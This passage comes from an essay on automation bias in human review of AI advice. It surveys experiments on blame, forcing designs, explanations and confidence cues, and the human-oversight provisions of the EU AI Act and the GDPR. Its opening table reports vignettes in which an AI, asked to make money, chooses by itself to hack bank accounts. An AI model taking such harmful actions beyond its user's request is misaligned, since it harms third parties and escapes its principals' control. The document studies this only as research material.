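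The employee was worse off with an AI than with a human colleague to share the blame, but the study doesn't show that working with an AI makes a person more responsible than working alone, because it had no employee who worked alone. Participants had to split a fixed total, and they gave the AI about 35 points, which an employee without a partner would presumably have had to bear.

In Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), the stories made clear who had decided what. Someone's bank account was hacked, and participants rated the human and the AI separately from 0 to 100:

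| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| A user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decided by itself to seek money and hack accounts | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told a person to hack accounts, and the person did | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told a person to make money, and the person chose to hack accounts | 94 | 26 |

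The results of these three papers conflict less than they seem to. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more than the human when the AI had chosen the harmful act. Nyilasy and colleagues left open who had made the error, so their participants had to rely on general beliefs about people and machines. In the punishment experiment, the person had plainly made the selfish choice, so the adviser's identity could make little difference. When Leib and colleagues asked about responsibility on a single scale, people assigned about two points in 100 more to someone who followed an AI than to someone who followed a human. Evaluators apparently didn't think this difference was worth paying to act on.

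None of these stories quite matches an operator who approves a recommendation she believes is correct. The closest is the person who hacks accounts on the AI's instruction, whom participants blamed heavily. But he knew he was committing a crime, while a physician who follows a wrong diagnosis is trying to help. Her case may be closer to the loan team's, where nobody seems to have intended harm.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

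Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone deserves the blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap. On his account, people can fairly be blamed only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that changes its behaviour as it learns may do something that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted or prevented. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and it makes no sense to blame the machine, so nobody is responsible for the harm.

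Several philosophers reject or limit the idea of a responsibility gap. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the gap is several different problems that need different remedies. Daniel Tigard denied the same year that the gap exists. Nyilasy and colleagues cite Maximilian Kiener's idea of "responsibility abundance", the problem that too many parties could be responsible rather than none.

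Matthias's argument also proves less about advice systems than it may seem to. A hospital can't predict which scans its software will misread, but it can find out how often the software misreads them, and it is responsible for deciding whether that error rate is acceptable. If the hospital decided carefully and the physician then followed the advice for good reasons, perhaps nobody is to blame for the patient's injury, but that was also true of careful decisions with bad results before anyone used computers.

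Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries about the opposite problem, that the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because it protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish drew on accidents in aviation and nuclear power, where public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes.

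The Patriot shootdowns involved something like each of these problems. The British inquiry found eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, so no one person was clearly at fault. This only partly fits the responsibility gap Matthias describes, because designers had set the software's overly broad criteria and could have changed them. In the F/A-18 case, the Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director. If Hawley is right that the error came from much earlier decisions by others, the director was a moral crumple zone.

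Matthias's claim is about who deserves blame and Elish's is about who gets it, so both can be true. People might blame an operator precisely because nobody else seems to be at fault. Experiments on blame can test only Elish's claim, and their results are mixed. The loan studies fit it, since people held the human more responsible when they did not know who had made the error. The radiology studies are weaker evidence, because the radiologist could see the AI's flag and was free to change her mind. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies of self-driving cars that found the opposite, with people blaming the humans less than the systems.

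In their own study, a user asked an AI to make money and it did so by hacking, which he had not chosen. Participants blamed the AI more than the user, but they still gave him 50 points of blame out of 100, even though his request was innocent. When a further version added a developer who had skipped the safety tests, people blamed the user significantly less, even though he had also left the AI unsupervised, and their ratings of the AI hardly changed. An operator may therefore get less blame if a court or inquiry also examines what the developer did. A court can't make software pay damages, however much survey participants blame it, so a person or a company has to pay or the victim gets nothing.

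## What reduces automation bias and unreliable accounts

A measure can improve an operator's decisions without making her later account of them more reliable. If software makes a physician wait 30 seconds before it shows a diagnosis, she may think harder about the case, but nobody can check afterwards what she thought. If the software instead records her diagnosis before showing its own, a reviewer can see whether she changed her mind, though she may still follow wrong advice.

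According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), most remedies for overreliance either get people to consider the evidence for themselves or help them understand how reliable the AI is. Accountability, an older remedy, influences people's motives.

### Making people answer for their decisions

Pilots who know they will have to justify shutting down an engine have a reason to check the gauges first. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were in the 1998 cockpit experiment in which pilots remembered signs of a fire that never appeared. The differences in accountability made no significant difference to performance. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues and less likely to make errors.

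Holding pilots accountable made no detectable difference, and an airline cannot make them feel accountable. The feeling may also not be what makes pilots check. Conscientious pilots probably both check more and feel more accountable, and a pilot who has just checked everything may find it easier to say that he felt accountable. The same doubt applies to *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), which found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance.

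Jovchevski and colleagues describe a flight simulation, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, in which participants who were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were accountable only for their tracking or for nothing. People seem to check what they expect to be questioned about. A hospital that questions its radiologists mainly about how many scans they read in an hour might therefore get faster reading and less checking.

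In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat-identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

It isn't clear why accountability helped in these experiments but not in the 1998 one. Professional pilots may already expect to answer for every flight, so being held accountable by an experimenter may add little. But that doesn't explain why accountability also had no significant effect in the hiring experiment with psychology students.

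The timing and the audience may matter more. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify how they reached it to someone whose views they don't know. To prepare for objections from any side, they have to look for weaknesses in their own view. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to collect arguments for what they have already done, and people who know what their audience wants to hear tend to shift their views towards it.

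This is a problem for accident inquiries, because operators have to explain themselves when they are most likely to be defensive, after they have acted and usually after they have learned the outcome. It also suggests that accountability can make automation bias worse. If a clerk knows that her supervisor favours the computer's category, the easiest way to satisfy him is to accept it.

Accountability can also make people think harder about the wrong things. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a 1989 study by Tetlock and Boettger in which accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details. Much of the older research on accountability concerned people dealing with other people, and Wilkins, in an Arizona State University thesis, is unsure whether it applies to work with automation.

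### Deciding before seeing the advice

An operator who has to give her own answer before seeing the machine's must look at the evidence, and she will notice if the machine disagrees. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested this design and two similar ones. The 199 people included in the analysis looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient and explained its choice. It was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, which was still visible in the photograph.

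Some participants saw the advice at once. Others had to answer before seeing it, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, were meant to interrupt quick acceptance.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | (received no advice) | 64% | 48% |
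| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs prevented some of the errors, but people who used them still did much worse on these questions than people without AI.

The designs also seem to have made people less accurate when the advice was correct. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the overall figures imply that people given correct advice chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw it immediately and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. This is a rough calculation from adjusted averages, but it would explain why total accuracy hardly changed. Forcing designs are most useful where following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

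The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is better than waiting half a minute. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but did not trust or like them significantly less. But participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to give lower ratings for trust and preference. A company that chooses software by user satisfaction might end up with the less safe version.

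*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a newer trial with physicians, found no benefit from judging first. Seventy American physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 customised to discuss diagnoses. One group used the AI from the start. The other wrote down its own answers, showed them to the AI, then kept or revised them. The group that started with the AI scored 85% and the group that answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points against). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that answered first did 8.9 points worse (1.1 to 16).

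The AI alone scored nearly 90%, so most of its advice was worth following. A design that makes people more independent will tend to lower their scores under these conditions, and the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is bad.

Everett and colleagues told the AI giving the second opinion to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. A physician who gets her own idea back may mistake it for independent confirmation. To prevent this, the AI should finish its analysis before it receives hers.

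The main worry about judging before seeing the AI's advice is that people will stick to what they wrote. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which people often discounted advice that was far from their first judgement, but also a study in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed with those estimates. In the GPT-4 trial, 14 of the 43 physicians who answered first did not continue the conversation after the AI responded, but all 14 still changed something in their answers. Physicians can evidently revise a written answer, at least when no colleague will see the earlier version.

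### What a stored first judgement reveals

Storing the first judgement does more for the operator's later account than for the decision. If a file contains only the advice and the final decision, and the two agree, a reviewer can't tell whether the operator followed the machine or had reached the same view by herself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes this criticism of research that measures only how often people agree with an AI. With a first judgement on file, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when the person and the AI initially disagree:

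| First judgement | AI's advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person gave up a correct answer |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resisted wrong advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person accepted a correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person rejected a correction |

Everett and colleagues recorded physicians' first answers in half of their design, so they could compare these with the answers physicians gave after the AI's second opinion. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

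If the person and the AI agreed from the start, the record doesn't show how much the person relies on the AI. In the invented clinic, the physician and the machine agree on 812 of the 1,000 patients, so a stored reading would be evidence about her reliance only for the other 188. For the 812, it would still support her account by showing that she reached her view before she saw the machine's, but nobody could know whether she would have kept that view if the machine had disagreed.

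When the judgement is a number, a reviewer can also estimate how far the advice moved it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this measure the weight of advice. Rosbach and colleagues estimated it for the pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment. If one of them said that she had barely considered the AI's figure, a long series of estimates showing that it had shifted her judgements would be good evidence against her claim. A single estimate would not be enough, because people also change their judgements when they look again without advice.

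A first judgement is only useful if the operator means it. Someone who knows that the machine's answer is coming may type whatever is quickest, and the record will then show a change of mind that never happened. The extra step also takes time. In the GPT-4 trial, physicians who answered first spent 688 seconds on a case and the others spent 631, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the procedure, the gap grew to 92 seconds and was significant.

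### Why explanations can increase wrong agreement

An explanation should help an operator catch a mistake by giving her something to check. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking easier than accepting the advice. But an explanation can also make the machine look competent, so the operator thinks a check is less likely to find an error and may check less than before.

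Several studies found that explanations did not prevent harm from wrong advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased predictions made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, with or without standard explanations. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, wrong suggestions led people to wrong answers whether the AI gave only a label, added written reasons or highlighted parts of the text. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which explanations sometimes increased automation bias.

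The format may make a large difference. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats:

| Format of the advice | AI's diagnosis was correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
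|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.)

Only the step-by-step format improved accuracy significantly. The result for the list is surprising because physicians use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Perhaps a ranked list looks as if someone has already considered the alternatives.

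Step-by-step reasoning may have helped the radiologists only because the AI was right more often in that format and so gave them better advice. When Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI did equally well in every format, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage. They argue that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help mattered most, and another analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

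The figures for wrong agreement also call for caution. They cover seven wrong diagnoses for the list, five for the plain answer and four for the step-by-step format, and these were not all the same cases. The radiologists also did not record a first judgement, so some may have reached the AI's wrong diagnosis by themselves. This evidence is too weak to justify banning lists, but a hospital that plans to use them should test them first.

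Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), tried to separate the good and bad effects of explanations. In an online experiment, 200 people classified prices with advice from an AI, and some also saw which features had led to its answer. The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice. Greater transparency was directly associated with fewer such switches. It was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a tendency to assign it more responsibility, both of which were linked to more switches. A study that measured only the overall effect could find none, even though explanations were helping some decisions and harming others.

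These are statistical paths, and the researchers varied only the explanations, not trust or responsibility. Switching to the AI's answer might have made people trust it more and feel less responsible.

Some explanations are meant to make decisions fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people without relevant expertise made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Their decisions were significantly less biased by sex and ethnicity with the charts than when they decided alone. But the researchers had balanced the recommendations across groups, so the advice itself could have made decisions fairer. The improvement over the same kind of advice without charts was marginal.

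The researchers had also generated the bias figures at random, so the charts contained no information about which recommendations to doubt. If the charts helped, they probably did so by reminding people that bias was possible, and a single sentence on the screen might do the same.

An AI's explanations do little to make an operator's account of her decision checkable, and may make it harder to check by giving her reasons to repeat. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites a finding that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A physician who already suspects a tumour may therefore copy the AI's bad argument for that diagnosis into her notes without noticing the flaw.

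Users' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations will help them notice an AI's errors. In a study by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, people judged with an AI's help whether a meal was above a certain fat content. They recognised the AI's errors better when it showed them similar meals, but they preferred and trusted it more when it listed the ingredients it had identified.

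### Telling people when to doubt the machine

General warnings and training offer weak protection against automation bias. Skitka told her students that the aid could be wrong, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours on a course about language models, and planted errors still misled them. Alberdi (2009) notes that organisations favour training and new procedures, although these do not address all the causes of apparent overreliance. Kahn and colleagues write that interface design contributes to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

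A warning about a particular case is more useful because the operator then knows where to spend her effort. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

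Physicians given these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. Some of it might have come from the other three, where a green light could have encouraged physicians to accept good advice. The physicians received both cues together, so the trial doesn't show whether the benchmark figure added anything to the effect of the traffic light.

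The traffic light may also work less well in a hospital than it did in the trial. The researchers had written the errors into the recommendations, so other language models were unlikely to make the same ones. In real use, models with similar training data may all be wrong about the same rare disease.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and its traffic light turns red for eight of those and for nine of the 90 correct ones. A physician who checks only the 17 red cases can catch eight errors, and only two of the 83 green cases are wrong. If the rating models share most of the AI's mistakes, the light might turn red for only three of the ten errors and still for nine correct cases. Seven of the 88 green cases are then wrong. That is 8%, barely below the 10% she would face without the light, but she will probably check these cases less.

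The trial doesn't quite show that the nudge preserves clinical judgement, though its abstract describes it that way. A physician who accepts green advice and rejects red advice now relies on four machines instead of one, which can still be good for the patient. If she later has to explain her decision, the stored colour shows what warning she received but not what she made of it, and a lawyer could easily question her about a red light on file.

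Telling people how confident the AI is may not be enough by itself. In the meal experiment, some of the people who saw the advice immediately also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain. They did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

### Software that questions the operator

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two tools that make it harder to accept advice without thinking. A reflection machine presents the operator with questions, such as why the system might have made this recommendation, what else could explain the findings, and whether anything about the patient is unusual. A defeater is a signal that gives the operator a reason to doubt the advice. It may cast doubt on the data behind a recommendation (for example, because the scan is blurred) or present evidence for a different conclusion, such as laboratory values more typical of condition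 B when the system has suggested condition A.

These tools address different failures. Showing the laboratory values helps a physician who would not have looked them up. Asking questions might help a physician who knows the values but defers to the machine anyway, because she has to explain why she is disregarding them.

One objection is that people could also defer to the reflection machine. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that the risk is smaller because the machine asks questions and does not state facts. This is only partly convincing, because most physicians would hear a suggestion in "Have you considered a pulmonary embolism?" Their own examples of what a reflection machine might do also include pointing out inconsistent data, which it could get wrong.

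Jovchevski and colleagues accept several other limits. The tools take time to use, so they won't help a crew that has a minute to decide whether to fire. Too many warnings would overload people or get them into the habit of clicking through. Mandatory questions could also become routine, so they suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that depend on the operator's answers. A person who uses such a system for months may still learn which answers end the questioning.

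Counter-evidence can also do harm when the machine is right. In the invented clinic, a defeater that persuaded the physician to trust her own negative readings and send flagged patients home would double the harm in that group. A defeater therefore needs to appear more often when the advice is wrong than when it is right, or it will only make people more sceptical in general.

The case for both tools still rests mostly on reasoning about how they should work. Some evidence for related designs is encouraging. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. A test of the tools themselves would need to include both correct and wrong advice, and to run long enough for people to get bored with the questions.

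### Do reason fields record reasons?

Many organisations could add a simpler safeguard, a compulsory box where the operator explains why she accepted or rejected the advice. Her explanation probably depends on when she writes it.

If a decision-maker records her reasons after deciding, she already knows what she needs to justify, so she will mostly write justifications. These are weak evidence of whether she checked the AI's advice.

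Writing down reasons before the decision is more promising, because those reasons can have influenced it. Writing them may also change how people decide. In a think-aloud study, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues noted that explaining their thinking during the task might lead people to put in more effort and behave differently. This effect distorts a researcher's measurements but might be useful in a hospital. The benefit could fade once writing reasons becomes routine, as with Bainbridge's plant operators, who could copy numbers into a log without noticing what they were.

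If only overrides need a written reason, accepting the advice is the quickest way to finish a case. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that such rules make disagreeing more work and turn the machine's output into the default, so that over time people challenge it less even when they have grounds to. But the child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania were less likely to follow wrong scores even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Requiring a reason for every decision would treat both choices alike, but busy staff might just paste in the machine's explanation.

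A better record would depend less on what the operator writes. Suppose the physician's file shows that she entered "no abnormality" at 10:02, the AI's flag appeared at 10:03, she reopened the image for 40 seconds, and she ordered a biopsy at 10:05, giving "a faint shadow" as the reason. A later claim that she had been suspicious from the start would conflict with the file. If she says instead that the flag made her look again and she then saw the shadow, the file fits her account. But it would also fit if she had decided on the biopsy as soon as the flag appeared and reopened the image only to find something to write down.

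The form could also ask the physician separately what she thought before the advice, whether the advice changed her mind, and what evidence supports the decision. People will not always answer accurately, especially about how much the advice influenced them. But separate questions would let her write "I followed the flag, and the shadow supports it", whereas a single box marked "clinical reason" encourages her to mention only the shadow.

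## Whether human review does what the law expects of it

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to build certain systems so that people can oversee them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. Both laws are based on the assumption that human review protects the person the decision is about.

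### What the rules require

Article 14 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) covers high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring, credit assessment or law enforcement. It requires the company that develops a system (the provider) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) assigns these people, who must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

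These requirements concern what overseers are able to do. Article 14 requires an actual check only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police and border control.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the 2 August 2026 start date for uses such as hiring and credit. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

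Article 22 of the GDPR already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them significantly, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's guide *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has expressly agreed to. Even then, the person may be entitled to human intervention.

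An organisation can try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a reviewer, even one who contributes nothing. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that produces credit scores. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a loan decision can count as automated if it was decisively based on the score, even if a bank employee had the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

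The court's test is hard to apply to the invented clinic. The best decision there matched the machine's output for every kind of patient, so a physician who read each scan and weighed it perfectly against that output would have decided as the machine did. Whether her decisions were "decisively based" on the machine depends on whether a court looks at how she reasoned or at what would have changed the result.

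The UK GDPR treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*. The EU may also amend its own version. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights campaign group EDRi, reports that an early draft by member states dropped a proposed change to Article 22. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks have to wait until the European Parliament agrees its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

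### The argument for human review

Neither law spells out why a reviewer should do any good. We can reconstruct the usual argument as four premises:

1. The reviewer can detect the machine's errors.
2. The reviewer will do so.
3. The reviewer's stated reasons show how the case was decided.
4. Someone is therefore answerable for the decision.

Article 14 does not cover reviewers' reasons. But a rejected applicant who wants to challenge a decision needs to know how it was reached, and the reviewer is the obvious person to ask.

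### Catching the errors of a better machine

People often cite the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez reviewed as a sign that humans add little to a good machine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources, but they did not do significantly better than the others. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

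However, the physicians could ask the model whatever they liked and were not reviewing its work. The researchers had carefully refined the instructions for the model working alone, so many physicians may never have seen an answer as good as those that earned its high score. That score comes from only three attempts at the six cases. The trial shows that physicians can fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them, but it did not measure how often they would have caught its mistakes.

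Models have improved a lot since GPT-4. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, reports that human experts correctly answer about 65% of a set of doctoral-level science questions. GPT-4 answered 39% correctly in 2023, and the leading model in 2026 answers about 94% correctly. Exam results are a poor guide to performance with patients, but a reviewer today is more likely to be checking a model with more knowledge than she has.

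In the 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues, as in the earlier one, the AI alone scored higher than the physicians who worked with it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was fairly small (0.23 standard deviations). The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

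This comparison is demanding because an organisation often doesn't know in advance which of the two is better. People with AI also did better on average than people without it. A reviewer who is less accurate overall can still catch a machine's errors if she makes different ones. The child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania could recognise some wrong scores because they had information about the families that the scores did not reflect.

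Whether review reduces errors depends on how many she corrects and how many she adds. Suppose a machine chooses between two options and is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but also wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct decisions. The error rate after review is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

and review helps only if *e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*. Take a made-up reviewer who corrects half of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides just 2% of its correct decisions:

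| Machine's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% |
| 4% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 2.5% |

The same reviewer removes about a third of a mediocre machine's errors but more than doubles those of a very good one. In practice, she would probably behave differently with each machine. She might override the very good one less often, which would prevent some of the harm, but she might also check it less and so correct fewer of its errors.

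The table weights all errors equally, unlike Article 14, which aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a reviewer catches the dangerous errors, such as a tenfold overdose, review can be worthwhile even if it adds many trivial ones. Most of these experiments measured average accuracy, which would not show this benefit.

Checking can also be easier than deciding. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease may confirm it with a blood test once it appears in a machine's output. An official who reviews a prediction that someone will commit another crime has no such test and can only compare the prediction with her own.

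People can disagree about whether an AI system has made an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that it will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, so the ratio is 75%. This is unfair by the provider's standard, but the employer might disagree, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios. A reviewer who looks at one application at a time would not notice the pattern, because each of the seven invitations could be reasonable by itself.

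### Losing the skill to check

The World Economic Forum article takes Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use and applies it to people who oversee AI. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and writes none herself may lose the sense of what a contract has left out.

The problem is in one respect more serious for AI advice, because Bainbridge's operators had once run the plant by hand, whereas a lawyer who starts work today may never draft a contract without AI. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish losing skills from losing the chance to develop them.

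The article offers no measurement of either, but *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides some. Before four centres in Poland began using AI, experienced physicians there found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28% of colonoscopies. A few months later, they found one in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The patients were different and other things may have changed at the centres, so the study does not prove that AI caused the drop.

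If the machine is better than the reviewer, her loss of skill may not matter for patients while the machine works, but we can no longer assume that she can detect its errors. In the formula, *c* falls as her skill fades, and *f* may rise. The article suggests that professionals should regularly work without the system, as pilots fly without autopilot. If the machine is more accurate, this practice leads to more errors in real cases.

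### Whether reviewers correct what they could correct

The experiments described earlier are strong evidence against assuming that people who can catch an error will do so. The students in Skitka's experiment followed most of the wrong instructions even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. They also knew the aid could be wrong, so they had much of the awareness that Article 14 is meant to ensure.

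Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the awareness duty will achieve much as it stands. Article 14 places it on the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions. But automation bias also depends on workload, training and working conditions, which the deployer controls. A provider could decide that a printed warning is enough. Another part of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Laux and Ruschemeier think this requirement could plausibly be read to include a duty about automation bias, although the text does not mention one.

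The duty is also hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a court could treat biased decisions as evidence that the provider or deployer had failed to create that awareness. Someone would then have to prove the bias, but a single decision is rarely enough to prove it, and rerunning the process as an experiment would be expensive. They expect courts to rely on psychologists, who might check the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. Speed alone would not show whether the reviewer had no time or didn't use it, as with the quick approvals of Lavender's targets.

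They also warn about the opposite mistake of overriding AI advice unnecessarily. A provider who fears a fine for automation bias has an incentive to display doubts about the output and encourage overrides, and the deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences of needless ones.

They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. This would keep the standards current, but the findings often conflict. Accountability reduced errors in some experiments and had no measurable effect in others, so a provider could find a study to support almost any design.

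Testing the reviewers would be more informative. The EDPS describes software for security staff that occasionally inserts a fictional threat into an X-ray image and tells them straight afterwards whether they spotted it. A hospital or bank could plant wrong recommendations in the same way, provided it removed them before anyone acted on them. This would show how many errors reviewers catch, though it would not prove that bias caused a particular decision. Reviewers who expect to be tested might also be more careful, which would be an advantage as long as the tests continue.

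Reviewers may also notice an error and leave it alone. The EDPS cites a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. It used one AI system designed to reduce bias and one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. Teaching them about automation bias would not have changed those priorities. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because their targets rewarded volume.

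The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The operator needs a means of intervening, access to relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting the decisions to be fair. The Polish clerks had a means of intervening, but some of their managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Article 14 mostly concerns the first two conditions, because a provider that builds a stop button cannot prevent managers from punishing people who use it.

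Sterz and colleagues call these conditions necessary, but they are not sufficient. Skitka's students seem to have met all four, and the aid still misled them.

### Reasons as evidence of how a case was decided

Under the SCHUFA ruling, the legal status of a decision depends on what caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier write that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. The most obvious evidence is the employee's own account, such as her statement that she refused a loan because the applicant's income was irregular.

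That account may be sincere and still wrong, as with the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that no instrument had displayed. Too little research exists on the reasons people give after AI advice to say how often this happens, so a court can't assume it is rare.

A false account of the decision can harm the applicant. Suppose he reads that his income was the problem and sends proof that it is steady. If the employee actually followed the score, which was low for another reason, the proof will change nothing, and the applicant will have lost his chance to challenge the real reason.

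The bank could get better evidence by giving comparable employees the same files with different scores. If their decisions nearly always change with the score, the score determines most loan decisions at that bank, whatever the employees write. This result is weak evidence about any one applicant's case. But according to Laux and Ruschemeier, the court in the SCHUFA case considered the whole process of granting a loan, and evidence about many decisions suits that approach.

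### Who answers for the decision

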